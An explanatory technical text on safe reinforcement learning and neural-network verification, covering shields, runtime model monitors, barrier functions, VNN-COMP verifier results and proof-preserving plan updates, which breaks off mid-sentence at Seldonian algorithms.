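*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) shows how an explicit limit on risk can make a learned policy safer. An agent learned to cross an 8 × 8 grid by inferring a reward from 10,000 demonstrations, none of which entered an unsafe cell. Because the agent never saw a failure, the reward it inferred treated unsafe cells like ordinary ones, and its policy had an 82.6 per cent chance of entering one within 64 steps. Zhou and Li then set a limit of 20 per cent and used a model checker to test each policy during learning. Whenever a policy exceeded the limit,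 the checker produced counterexamples for the agent to learn from. The final policy had a risk of 19.0 per cent. Changing only the limit, to 5 per cent, reduced the risk to 4.2 per cent. The checker could calculate these risks only because it had the grid's exact transition probabilities.

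## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A model checker can calculate how risky a finished policy is. An engineer can also run this calculation in advance for every state and action, store the results, and use them to block dangerous actions while the agent runs. The component that blocks these actions is called a *shield*. The agent still learns by maximising its reward, and the designer doesn't have to express safety in the reward.

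### Safe choices or safe replacements

A *pre-shield* looks up which actions are permitted in the current state and gives the agent the list before it chooses. The learning algorithm applies this list as an action mask. A *post-shield* checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts masks. Post-shields work with any algorithm, but they can cause it to assign rewards to the wrong action. Suppose the drone chooses to enter the corridor beside the building, and the shield makes it turn back, which loses 1 point. If the algorithm assigns that loss to "enter", its estimate of the value of entering will be wrong. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends crediting the reward to the action the agent actually performed. The article also suggests replacing an unsafe action with a similar one or the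 agent's second choice, because a drone that has to brake after every mistake explores very little.

In some states no action is safe enough. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) then lets the agent choose among the least risky actions, which is sensible, but the promised limit on risk no longer holds.

Either kind of shield has to stay in place after training. If a shield always kept a drone from hitting the building during training, the drone may never have learned to avoid it and could crash on its first flight without the shield.

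### Ruling out every collision

A shield for absolute safety treats the environment as an opponent, so it takes no account of how likely a gust is. Its algorithm works backwards from the forbidden states:

1. Put every forbidden state into a set D of dangerous states.
2. Add every state in which the environment can force the agent into D, whatever the agent does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

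The shield then permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie outside D. Every state outside D has at least one such action, since otherwise step 2 would have added the state to D. That action leads to another state outside D, where the same holds, so an agent that starts outside D can stay outside it forever. The shield also does not change any policy that is certain to be safe. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

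For the drone, D starts with the collision state. We assume the drone has to move at every step. A gust could turn any move out of the corridor into a collision, so the first round adds the corridor to D. At the corridor entrance, the drone can still turn back without risk, so the second round adds nothing and the algorithm stops. The shield blocks one action, entering the corridor.

The backward search also keeps the drone from getting trapped in the corridor. The earlier rule, which considered only single moves, let the drone enter by the sheltered way in and then forbade every move out. The shield blocks the move in, although it is harmless in itself, because it leads to a state in D. If the corridor were several cells long and too narrow to turn around in, each round of the search would add one more cell to D, from the windy exit back to the first cell inside.

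### Allowing a small risk

Where nobody can rule out a collision, the designer can choose a threshold ε, the highest acceptable risk, and a horizon h, the number of steps to look ahead. Let x_h(s) be the lowest possible probability of reaching a forbidden state within h steps of state s. It is always 1 for a forbidden state, and x₀ is 0 for every other state. The risk of taking action a in state s is the average of x over the states that may follow:

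risk_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x_{h−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Then x_h(s) is the smallest of these risks over the available actions, and the shield permits the actions whose risk is at most ε. This is a *dynamic program*, which means that it calculates each row of a table from the row before:

| Steps ahead | Lowest risk at the entrance | Lowest risk in the corridor | Risk of entering |
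|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0975 |

A shield with a threshold of 0.05 therefore blocks the drone from entering, while one with a threshold of 0.10 allows it. But with a horizon of one step, the risk of entering appears to be only 0.05, so even the stricter shield would allow it.

The horizon can't be infinite, because a small risk at every step adds up to near certainty if the flight never ends. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests using the mission length or battery life as the horizon.

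In practice, the computer may not be able to look that far ahead. Jansen and colleagues used a horizon of ten steps for Pac-Man, which was too short when three or four ghosts could surround him. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. In their largest maze, with four ghosts, Pac-Man won practically no games with or without a shield, although the shield raised his average score from −129 to 340.

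Jansen and colleagues also used a different threshold, which compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available. With δ set to 0.5, their shield permits any action with up to twice the lowest risk. The agent therefore always has at least one permitted action, even when every action is dangerous. But if the lowest risk is zero, any multiple of it is also zero, so the shield blocks every action that carries some risk whenever δ is above zero. The drone can turn back safely at the corridor entrance, so this shield would block it from entering.

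### Risks that add up over a flight

With the fixed threshold of 0.10, the drone can enter the corridor, come back out and enter again. The calculated risk of entering is 0.0975 each time, so the shield permits it each time. Two such trips involve four risky moves, and the chance of a collision is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.1855.

After seven trips, a collision is more likely than not. A trained drone would have no reason to make that many trips, since it loses 2 points on each one, but a drone exploring at random might, and a shield is supposed to work for any policy.

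Jansen and colleagues warn that, even with their shield, a sequence of bad choices may violate the specification with high probability. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* considers counting earlier trips and refusing the second, but argues that such methods are hard to compute and restrict an agent for risks it has already survived. Refusing every trip would often leave the agent with no permitted action. The article therefore accepts that the whole flight may exceed the limit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ignores past risk, to keep the calculation tractable.

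Ideally, a shield would keep every policy within the limit and never interfere with a policy that already respects it. A shield for absolute safety does both. But for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) give a five-state model in which no shield can do both, in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

A version of their example uses two districts. Each morning the drone gets a delivery in the east or the west of the town with equal probability. Each district has a short cut with a collision risk of 0.10 and a safe way round. The overall risk must not exceed 0.05. A drone that takes the short cut in only one district has an overall risk of 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, which is acceptable. To avoid interfering with either the east-only or the west-only policy, the shield has to permit the short cut in both districts, because during a flight in one district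 it cannot observe what the drone would have done in the other. It then also permits a drone that takes both short cuts, whose overall risk of 0.10 exceeds the limit.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their *optimistic shield* keeps a running total of the risk that the agent has added by not taking the safest action. It weights each addition by the probability of getting that far. With a limit of 0.10 in the original corridor example, the first entry adds 0.0975, which is within the limit. The drone survives the round trip with probability 0.9025, so a second entry would add 0.9025 × 0.0975 = 0.088. That would bring the total to 0.1855, so the shield blocks the move.

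This solves the problem of repeated trips but not that of the two districts. Each short cut adds 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 to the total on its own flight, so the optimistic shield permits both. The *pessimistic shield* does guarantee the limit, because it assumes the most dangerous behaviour on every path the agent didn't take. In this example it blocks both short cuts, and in the experiments it was about as restrictive as a shield that allows no risk.

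A better compromise is to permit the eastern short cut and always block the western one, or the other way round. Heck and colleagues call such a shield *saturated*, meaning it could not permit any further policy without breaking the limit. Their algorithm works towards one by starting with a shield that permits only the safest actions and going through a log of the agent's choices. It permits a choice if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow is still within the limit. The order matters because whichever short cut comes first in the log uses up all the risk that the limit allows.

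The algorithm can also collect the log as the agent runs, but it must update the shield only between flights. If it updated during a flight, an eastern flight would use the allowance for the eastern shortcut, and a western flight would use the same allowance for the western one.

On a 13 × 8 grid, Heck and colleagues tested a delivery drone that had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety. They set the limit at 20 per cent:

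| Shield | Chance of disaster | Share of choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all |
| No risk allowed | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limit on the risk added by each decision | 24.0% | about 100% |
| Built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Updated between flights | about 16% | 53.8% |

The shield with a limit on each decision had no effect here. On a larger grid, however, it kept a similar drone's risk at 13.9 per cent while permitting 91.5 per cent of the drone's choices, whereas the shield built from logs permitted 74.3 per cent. The shield with a limit on each decision can therefore be better for a particular agent, but the designer has to check that agent.

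The shields with a guarantee are slower and need more memory, up to about 430 megabytes in these tests. The slowest still answered about 700 queries per second, more than enough for a drone that decides once a second. A greater obstacle is that the method requires every transition probability in the model.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits every safe policy and no others, which seems to contradict the impossibility result. Both results can hold if the shield gets more information. For example, if the drone had to declare before take-off how it would divide its risk between the two districts, a shield could accept either safe policy and still refuse the one that takes both short cuts.

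### What happens to learning

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2025, reports two experiments with a simulated delivery drone. In the first, a second drone shares the grid. The shield's model assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds whatever that drone does. The researchers trained agents with and without a pre-shield and averaged the results over five runs. All the agents earned a reward for reaching the target and lost points for collisions and for each step.

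The shielded agent never collided and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually earned a similar reward after many collisions. The hard part of the task was avoiding the other drone, and the shield prevented those collisions from the start.

In the second experiment, each cell had its own wind direction, and the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone that way. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions in training. The unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest path, close to the buildings. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the agents still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With a threshold of 0, the agent had to fly all the way round, and its final reward was lower.

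The agents allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the agent with no shield and the agent allowed no risk. The agent allowed no risk had to take a longer route. The unshielded agent's lower reward is more surprising, because it could fly any path that a shielded agent could, so its best possible reward was at least as high. The difference must come from the learning process. The unshielded agent probably spent much of its training crashing and settled for a worse path.

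Pranger and Könighofer found something similar in 2026 on two other grids. In one, the agent crosses slippery tiles near lava. Shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 rarely fell in and soon earned high rewards. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the other grid, which an adversary patrols, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture, whereas the unshielded drone in the 2025 experiment eventually learned to avoid its opponent. How much a shield helps therefore seems to depend on how hard it is to learn to avoid the danger.

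These grids are small, and the researchers had an accurate model of each, so the experiments show what a shield can do for learning when its model is right. A shield may also slow learning, because an agent can sometimes learn something useful from unsafe states.

### When the model is wrong

With a threshold of 0.10, the shield lets the drone into the corridor at a certified risk of 0.0975. If the wind risk per pass is actually 0.10 rather than 0.05, the true risk of entering is 0.19, but the shield still calculates 0.0975. The margin for error is very small, since the true risk exceeds the threshold once the risk per pass is above about 0.0513.

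An engineer who knows only that the risk per pass is between 0.03 and 0.10 can calculate the shield for the worst value, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do. The shield then blocks the corridor, even if the true risk per pass is 0.04 and entering would carry a risk of only 0.078. These methods help only if the true value lies in the range.

Another approach is to check the model while the agent runs. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), call their version *Justified Speculative Control*. They start with a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, and a proof that a controller is safe for a physical system described by equations. The proof usually covers several possible actions at each moment, and the learning agent can choose the most rewarding of them. From the proof, a tool called ModelPlex derives two checks in ordinary arithmetic, each with its own proof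 of correctness:

- The *controller monitor* checks whether a proposed action is one of those that the proof covers.
- The *model monitor* checks whether the last observed movement agrees with the equations.

For the drone flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second, the controller monitor enforces the 30-metre limit worked out earlier. If the drone brakes for one second, the equations predict that it will travel 8.75 metres and slow to 7.5 metres per second. As long as the sensor readings match such predictions, the agent must choose from the actions proven safe. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent then never reaches an unsafe state, during or after training, provided the equations are accurate.

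Now suppose that ice on the rotors weakens the brakes and the drone travels 9.5 metres. The model monitor's check fails, and the algorithm then permits any action, because the list of proven actions relied on the brakes working properly. The best response may be one that isn't on the list, such as climbing over the wall. But the safety guarantee no longer holds, and the monitor detects the problem only after the drone has travelled too far. A refined version rewards the agent for reducing the gap between predicted and observed movement, which tends to bring it back to conditions that the model describes.

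Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that has to follow another car without hitting or losing it. They trained agents for up to 100,000 steps and then ran each policy from 12,848 starting positions. With the monitors, the longest-trained agent never crashed, while ordinary learning crashed from 10,492 positions. But the monitored agent lost the car in front from 12,375 positions, which the rule against crashing allows, and followed it properly from only 473. Ordinary learning succeeded from even fewer positions, 72. The test therefore mainly shows that the guarantee held, and gives little evidence about whether the method produces a useful driver.

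They also gave the distance between the cars a 5 per cent chance of shifting suddenly at each step, an error that the model didn't include. The protected agents then crashed from between 3 and 7 positions, depending on the length of training, compared with more than 10,000 for ordinary learning. When the shift happened half the time, there were 41 crashes, or 34 with the refined version. The method seems to tolerate occasional errors well, at least in this simple simulation, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

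A model monitor of this kind would not detect the wrong wind figure, because it flags events that the model rules out, and a gust that hits the drone is possible whether its probability is 0.05 or 0.10. Only a long record of flights could distinguish the two probabilities. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer avoid relying on such figures by requiring the proof to cover every disturbance within a stated bound. They argue that nobody can safely ignore a disturbance with a 5 per cent chance, because it may well occur during a long drive.

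When the designer has several candidate models, one algorithm permits only actions that are safe under every model the data haven't yet contradicted. It permits more actions as the agent rules out wrong models, but the correct model has to be among the candidates. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) explicitly states a similar condition and offers no guarantee in an environment that breaks the shield's assumptions.

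### Poor sensors, continuous motion and scale

The shields described so far assume that the agent knows exactly which state it is in. In fog, the drone might not know whether it is at the corridor entrance or already inside. A cautious shield permits only actions that are safe in every state that fits the observations. Finding good policies under such uncertainty is very hard, and no algorithm exists for some versions of the problem, but researchers have built cautious shields for moderately complicated examples.

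*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) adapts a shield designed for perfect sensors to unreliable ones, using a range for the probability of each sensor error. The *sound* version, which never classifies an unsafe action as safe if the ranges are correct, worked on smaller models but not on the largest. A version based on sampling could handle the largest models but lacks that guarantee. A shield also can't correct the labels it works with, so if a drone's camera mislabels a glass wall as open sky, the shield lets the drone fly into it.

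When motion is continuous, there are infinitely many positions and speeds to check. Designers can divide them into cells or use a *control barrier function*, a quantity that stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe, much like 2·b·d − v² in the braking proof. The shield then corrects the agent's steering whenever the quantity would otherwise fall below zero.

Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use this method to make a learning agent return to a moving charger on time. Suppose that the drone flies at up to 10 metres per second, the wind can take away up to 2, and the charger is on a truck 400 metres away that moves at up to 3. In the worst case the truck drives away for all the τ seconds that remain, so the drone needs

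τ ≥ (400 + 3τ) / (10 − 2), or τ ≥ 80.

The drone can explore freely while more than 80 seconds remain, and after that the shield steers it towards the truck. The requirement holds from the first training flight. However, the method assumes that the drone can change direction instantly and that the wind has a known limit, and Yüksel and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

State explosion, a problem in model checking, also affects shields. The best methods can handle models with billions of states, but a realistic environment may have far more. One Pac-Man maze still had about 10¹² states after Jansen and colleagues left out everything irrelevant to safety. They made this manageable by calculating the shield separately for each situation, looking only ten steps ahead, and treating the ghosts one at a time before combining the risks. The largest maze took 269,426 model checks and nearly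 six hours on one processor core.

Treating the ghosts separately may understate the danger, because the safest escape from one ghost can lead straight to another. Jansen and colleagues blame Pac-Man's defeats on the short horizon, but treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed.

Until recently, using a shield also took expertise that few reinforcement learning researchers have. TempestPy, a free software library by Pranger and Könighofer, calculates a shield from a model and a one-line safety requirement, and connects it to standard Python training programs. Pranger and Könighofer also provide MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds that generate their models automatically, so a beginner can train a shielded agent without knowing formal methods. For any other environment, someone still has to write the model and the code that matches the agent's observations to the model's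 states. TempestPy lists every state of the model, which limits it to small models for now.

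## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Instead of checking each action with a shield, an engineer can examine the policy itself and try to prove, before the drone takes off, that it will never choose a forbidden action. If the policy is a neural network f, the task is to show that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X,

where X is a region of inputs and Y is the set of permitted outputs. For example, X could contain all sensor readings with a wind speed above 30 kilometres per hour, and Y only the output "stay on the ground". The proof applies to one fixed set of weights, so the engineer has to repeat it after any retraining.

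### A network with two neurons

A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is the *ReLU*, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose the drone flies between two walls, and x is its position, from 0 at the left wall to 1 at the right. Two neurons compute

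h1 = max(0, x − 0.5) and h2 = max(0, 0.5 − x),

and the network's output is y = h1 + h2. This is the drone's distance from the centre line, so its true maximum is 0.5. A *verifier*, a program that checks such claims, has to work this out from the weights. Suppose the claim is that y is always below 0.8.

The simplest method is *interval arithmetic*, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since x is between 0 and 1, x − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so h1 is between 0 and 0.5. The same goes for h2. This gives an upper bound of 1 on their sum, which is too high to prove the claim. The bound is too high because the method adds the highest value of h1, reached at the right wall, to the highest value of h2, reached at the left wall, and the drone can't be at both walls at once.

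Splitting the input at 0.5 solves the problem. In the left half, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 0.5, so y is at most 0.5. In the right half, h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 0.5. The halves cover every position, so y is always below 0.8.

*Linear bound propagation* can prove the claim without a split, because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines. Here the upper lines are

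h1 ≤ 0.5·x and h2 ≤ 0.5·(1 − x),

and when we add them, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 0.5. This happens to be the true maximum. But the lines also allow y to be 0.5 at the centre, where it is really 0, and in a network with many layers such errors build up. Bound propagation is fast and, apart from rounding errors, never proves a false claim, but it may fail to prove a true one.

### Exact methods and the number of cases

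Exact methods search for a counterexample, in this case a position between 0 and 1 where y is at least 0.8. Each ReLU is either "on", when its output equals its sum, or "off", when its output is 0. Once the solver has decided which neurons are on, every remaining formula is linear, and linear programming can determine whether a solution exists:

- If h1 is on and h2 is off, y = x − 0.5, so x would have to be at least 1.3.
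- If h1 is off and h2 is on, y = 0.5 − x, so x would have to be at most −0.3.
- If both are on or both are off, x must be 0.5, where y is 0.

None of these cases contains a counterexample, so the claim is true.

A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ on-off combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Splitting the input ranges instead helps only when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each of their ranges gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. The verification problem is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*), so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

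Verifiers can often avoid checking most of the cases. In *branch and bound*, the verifier first calculates a bound for the whole region. If that bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the region or a neuron, calculates bounds for the parts, and splits further only where it still has no proof.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an exact solver that postpones splitting neurons into their two cases. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistencies, and splits a neuron only if it has to. *DeepSafe* (2017) calls the method sound and *complete*. Given enough time, a complete method either proves the claim or finds a counterexample.

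### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Reluplex's main test was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as turning left. One requirement is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, but the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

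These checks are now routine. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools settled all 186 of them, under a limit of 116 seconds each. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. SobolBox, a tool that looks for failures by sampling inputs, found 43 of the 47, so good testing would have caught most of the failures, but no amount of sampling could have proved the 139 properties that held. Engineers can now follow such a proof in MathWorks' tutorial *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

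### The verification competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. In 2025 the winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 cases in the main track, or 95 per cent, by either proving the claim or finding a counterexample. However, 1,080 of these cases involved tiny networks with about 4,000 *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. The winner's results on a selection of benchmarks from both tracks varied much more:

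| Networks | Parameters | Claim | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice suits the situation | 100% of 186 |
| Predicting the life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | The prediction responds sensibly to sensor changes | 100% of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A tiny change to the image doesn't change its label | 62.5% of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The same | 64.5% of 200 |
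| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | The same | 87.5% of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to between one pixel and all of them | 100% of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of the properties to be proved about it involve a change to only one pixel. Transformers also contain operations more complicated than ReLUs.

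The percentages don't show how often verification would succeed on an ordinary network. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the benchmark's designers removed the cases that a basic version of linear bound propagation could already prove, and the tools had only 100 seconds per case. The designers also developed α,β-CROWN, though other teams could propose benchmarks too.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes such networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One network labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent, the verifier α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A network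 trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled only 57.2 per cent of images correctly, and the label provably stayed correct under such changes for 35.5 per cent. Even with these networks, about 5 per cent of 60,000 checks exceeded the 1,000-second limit.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are ordinary software and can have bugs. The 2025 competition therefore included 50 deliberately false claims, each with a counterexample that is hard to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs of 12 of the false claims, and CORA, which came fourth, reported proofs of 18. The α,β-CROWN team had designed this test, which makes its perfect score less impressive, but the other tools' errors are still worrying.

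Rounding makes some errors hard to judge. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could break a claim on one computer and satisfy it on another. They counted 62 results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample when they required an exact violation on the competition's computers, and 495 when they accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. Of the 495, 437 came from SobolBox, whose developer describes its proofs as unsound. α,β-CROWN and another tool, nnenum, had none under either rule.

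Proving a slightly stricter bound than necessary gives engineers a safety margin. If y must stay below 0.8, a proof that it stays below 0.79 leaves room for small rounding differences on the drone's own processor.

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. The runner-up was Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Its high placing is impressive, but a verifier written largely by a language model is an odd thing to trust without checking. Kaulen and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to output their proofs, so that a separate program can check them. That program could be much simpler than the verifier, and nobody would have to trust the verifier's code.

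### From one decision to a whole flight

Proving that a network never gives bad advice in a certain situation doesn't prove that two aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft move and what the network advises a second later. *Reachability analysis* combines the network with a model of the motion and calculates, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could be in.

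Suppose the two neurons from the first example now steer the drone, and a gust w then moves it by up to 0.1 in either direction:

x_next = x + 0.5·(h2 − h1) + w.

The steering halves the drone's distance from the centre line. If the drone starts anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, it will be between 0.2 and 0.8 after one step, between 0.25 and 0.75 after two, and between 0.275 and 0.725 after three. It never touches the walls at 0 and 1.

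Plain interval arithmetic would miss this because it ignores the link between position and steering. It adds the largest possible position (0.9), steering (0.2) and gust (0.1) to get 1.2, which is beyond the right wall, even though a drone at 0.9 steers left. Reachability tools therefore describe the sets in ways that preserve this link. Some error usually remains and can grow with each step, so these proofs normally cover a limited time.

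Sasaki and colleagues compare four such tools on 12 problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed when the car in front suddenly slows down. The tools have to show that the car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds, during which the network makes 50 decisions. The starting gap can be anything from 79 to 100 metres, but the car's starting speed varies only between 30 and 30.2 metres per second. Covering speeds from 20 to 40 metres per second in intervals of that width would take 100 separate analyses, or 10,000 if the other car's speed had to vary as widely.

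The proof from immrax, one of the four tools, applies to a slightly different system because immrax models the network as adjusting the car's speed continuously, while the problem specifies an adjustment every 0.1 seconds.

### Barrier functions

Barrier functions, which some shields use to correct an agent's steering, can also extend a proof about a network to a flight of any length. Such a function B has to meet three conditions:

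1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(x_next) ≥ 0, whatever the gust.

B is at or above zero when the drone starts, and condition 3 keeps it there at every step. By condition 2, the drone can therefore never be in an unsafe state.

For the drone between the walls, B(x) = 0.4 − y works, where y = h1 + h2 is again the distance from the centre line. At the start y is at most 0.4, so B is at least 0. At either wall y is 0.5, so B is −0.1. If y is at most 0.4, the steering reduces it to at most 0.2 and a gust can then raise it to at most 0.3, so B is at least 0.1 after the step. The same B would work for gusts of up to 0.2, but stronger gusts could violate condition 3.

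When motion is continuous, condition 3 is usually replaced by a limit on how fast B can fall,

dB/dt ≥ −κ·B(x) for some κ > 0,

so the drone has to slow its approach to the boundary as B gets close to zero.

All three conditions are claims about a region of states, so a network verifier can check them, even if B is a neural network. To find a suitable B, researchers often train a second network. The 2025 competition included 12 cases of this type, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each case combined the barrier, the controller and the motion model in a single network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved six of the barriers valid and found counterexamples for the other six, so training alone doesn't ensure that a barrier works.

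### Why large models are out of reach

VGG-16 was the largest network in the 2025 competition. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as VGG-16. It is also a transformer. The transformers that were so difficult for the verifiers had only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier.

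Faster computers and better algorithms may narrow this gap, but someone would still have to choose which region X to check. For an image, the region usually contains one photograph and all versions of it with slightly different pixels. This definition is precise, but it almost certainly excludes a photograph of the same pedestrian taken a second later. One competition benchmark covers camera movements instead, but some of these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

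An engineer can also define the region with a second network that generates images. Kaulen and colleagues describe a generator that draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and uses four more numbers to control the surroundings. The region then has five dimensions instead of thousands, and α,β-CROWN settled all 21 claims about whether another network estimates the distance correctly, proving nine and disproving 12. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they may not cover a vehicle under a tarpaulin.

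Proving properties of text classifiers is harder still. The safeNLP benchmark deals partly with questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Such a question is reworded in different ways, and a language model turns each version into a list of 30 numbers, which is treated as a point. The claim to be proved is that a small classifier correctly labels every point in the smallest box containing those points. α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 claims and refuted 647.

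Either figure is hard to interpret for a chatbot. A box may leave out rewordings that nobody generated, and it may contain points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 647 counterexamples might be impossible to type. The designers suggest using verified classifiers to filter what reaches a larger system. Verifying a filter against harmful requests would first require a region that contains every harmful request and no harmless ones, and nobody knows how to define one.

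### Small controllers and narrow claims

Many safety-critical decisions don't need a large network. A drone may need millions of parameters to recognise a building, but far fewer to steer away from one at a known position. Engineers can therefore keep the steering network small and prove properties of it.

The 2025 competition included such a case, a controller for a simulated four-rotor drone. The claims concerned *Lyapunov stability*, which means roughly that the drone stays near its target and settles there. The proof uses a function similar to a barrier, but its value has to keep shrinking as the drone flies. α,β-CROWN was the only tool with a result on this benchmark, and it found 68 of the 80 claims true and 12 false. To make verification easier, the designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them, so an engineer would still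 need to show that the approximation is close enough to the real aircraft.

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment company, contributed the networks that predict the remaining life of components. The claims are narrow. One type requires the prediction to move consistently when the sensor readings shift steadily in one direction. Six of the seven tools settled all 62 claims, finding 39 true and 23 false. A maintenance engineer could use the 23 counterexamples to correct the networks without having to define a concept such as "pedestrian".

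## Keeping a guarantee while the agent goes on learning

A proof about the drone's steering network applies to one set of weights, and every training step changes those weights. A learning agent can also invalidate a proof by revising its environment model, for instance when new flights show that the wind is stronger than it had assumed. Some systems write new code for themselves, so the program that an engineer verified is no longer the one that runs. Repeating the whole proof after every change is usually impractical because proofs are slow and changes are frequent.

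### Changes that cannot break a proof

One solution is to let the agent make only changes that preserve the proof. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011; first published in 2000) identifies which changes do so. The agents follow plans in the form of automata, in which each state is a subtask and each transition depends on the actions taken. A model checker verifies the plan before the agent starts work. The agent then makes one small change to the plan at a time and rechecks the plan if necessary. If the check fails, the agent repairs the plan or tries a different change.

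Her example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover collects samples and hands them to the other, which takes them to the lander. The second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting to Earth. If the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan, nothing needs to be rechecked, because the old proof covered every sequence of actions that the old plans allowed, and the new plans allow only some of those. The same reasoning covers liveness properties, such as "whenever the first rover hands over samples, the lander eventually receives something". But the lander must keep at least one action in every state, because a plan that allows no sequences would satisfy any requirement.

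Adding an action can break the proof because it creates sequences that nobody checked. Redirecting a transition can break some rules and leave others intact. Suppose a low-battery signal used to send the drone from "inspect" to "recharge", and learning redirects it to "deliver", which the drone could already reach from "inspect" in other ways. The drone can't perform any action that was impossible before, so a rule that forbids an action still holds. But the rule that every low-battery signal is eventually followed by recharging may now be false, so the checker has to examine it again.

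For changes that need a recheck, Gordon wrote algorithms that examine only the affected part of the plan. In the best case, one was half a billion times faster than checking from scratch. Speed matters because the agent may have to wait for the result in the middle of a task.

A neural network has no equivalent of deleting one transition, because a single training step changes most of the weights slightly and may change any of the network's decisions. A designer can still block actions outside the network with a shield. The shield's guarantee holds for every policy, so it still holds however much the agent trains. But a shield needs a model of the environment. Without a model, the designer can test each new policy before the agent uses it.

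### Accepting an update only if it passes a test

In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed what they call *Seldonian algorithms*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user supplies a measure g of bad behaviour, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a maximum error probability δ. An algorithm a that learns from data D must then satisfy

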